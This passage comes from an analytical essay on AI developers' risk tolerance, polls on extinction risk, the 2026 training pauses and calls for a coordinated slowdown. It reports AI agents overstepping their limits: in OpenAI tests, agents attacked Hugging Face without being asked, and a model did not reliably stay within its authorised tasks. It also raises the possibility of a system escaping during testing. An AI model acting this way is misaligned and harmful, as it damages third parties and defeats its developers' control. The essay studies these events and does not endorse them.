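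Although 63% saw at least a moderate risk, only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk without supporting a pause. They may have thought the benefits were worth it or been among the 22% who were unsure. In the same survey, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), 43% would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the United States ahead.

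Other surveys suggest that most Americans don't reject AI outright. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed with the idea that creating AI would be wrong no matter what benefits it brought. But respondents may have been thinking of chatbots or better medicine. Supporting AI in general doesn't mean accepting a 10% risk of extinction, and none of these polls gives a figure for acceptable risk that could be compared with a developer's limit.

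### The pauses of 2026

A developer's conduct is better evidence than its opinions when that conduct involves a sacrifice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement-learning training meant for deployment of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed less severe incidents of its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

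In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

These were real sacrifices, because a few months' lead can be worth a great deal in this industry. On the small-gap view, we would expect developers to make them because they share the danger. A developer who cared only about the next product would have fixed the immediate problem and kept training.

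But more ordinary concerns explain the pauses better than fear of dying does. Every pause followed tests or training in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, and some of those agents attacked other people's computers. A company whose systems do that faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers even if nobody thinks about extinction. The shelved model would also have been hard to sell, because few businesses want an agent that ignores limits on what it may do. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had estimated a double-digit percentage chance of disaster well before these incidents, yet OpenAI paused only after its agents did visible damage.

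Concern for others could also explain the pauses. So could expected regulation, since a company that stops voluntarily may hope to avoid stricter rules. Several of these motives probably contributed, but the pauses don't show how much each one mattered.

Even if developers paused only because they feared for their own lives, short pauses would be weak evidence of the highest risk they would accept. The earlier founder, who consumes $4 million a year and expects to gain $1 billion, has a private limit of 16% under logarithmic utility. At an interest rate of 5%, getting the billion two weeks late costs about $1.9 million, which matters little to someone about to become so much richer. The founder should therefore agree to a two-week pause if it lowers the risk of death by about 0.01 percentage points. After the pause, the same founder could still launch at a 15% risk, since that is below the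 16% limit.

If competitors kept going and falling two weeks behind them permanently cost the founder a tenth of the billion, the pause would have to lower the risk by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Most of the founder's loss from pausing in this example comes from competition, so we can infer more about a company's motives if it pauses alone than if rivals have promised to do the same.

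Coxon's resignation is a clearer test because self-interest explains it poorly. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, and Axios wrote that a coming share sale could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Leaving can hardly have made him much safer. If it lowered the risk as much as the engineer's resignation did in the earlier example, it was worth about $1,000 to him. He may have wanted to ease his conscience, or to be known for the warning, which Axios says drew more than 110 million views. Either way, he wasn't acting like the developer in the models, and his departure leaves the decisions to people who were willing to stay.

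### Calls to slow down together

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that outsiders could check whether the companies keep their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

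Anthropic committed to only the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for others. This requires giving up some secrecy and control, but it doesn't by itself slow development. Amodei writes that a coordinated approach would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's endorsement was three words long and specified no policy.

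Barnett's test of whether laboratories feel forced to race is whether they lobby for rules to slow everyone down. In 2025, he knew of none that did. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing legislation that included speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, which counts against Barnett's view, at least for Anthropic.

Developers may still care about the danger. A company whose leaders didn't mind dying would have no reason to want everyone to slow down, except to protect its market. The appeal fits Shulman's description better, in which leaders want time for safety but would fall too far behind if they took it alone. They share the danger, so they have a reason to hold back, but holding back does much less good when someone else may launch anyway.

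Other explanations are less flattering. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing before the share sale, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough. Romero also says two American companies dominate the frontier, and he doesn't expect others to catch up. If he is right, slowing everyone down would help the leaders stay ahead. Cumhuriyet reports that about half of Americans in the Politico poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy.

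The warnings could be marketing, although telling investors that a product might kill them seems unlikely to raise its price. A stronger worry is that developers can safely support a slowdown without meaning it, because governments are unlikely to let it happen. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Romero quotes Chinese officials and state media attacking the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

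Musk's position would also leave much of the danger in place. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The attack on Hugging Face, however, happened during a test. If a system can escape while its developer is still testing it, a company that delays only the release gives up revenue without avoiding that risk.

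It would be more convincing evidence if a company gave up a substantial lead while its rivals kept going. In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious from outside.
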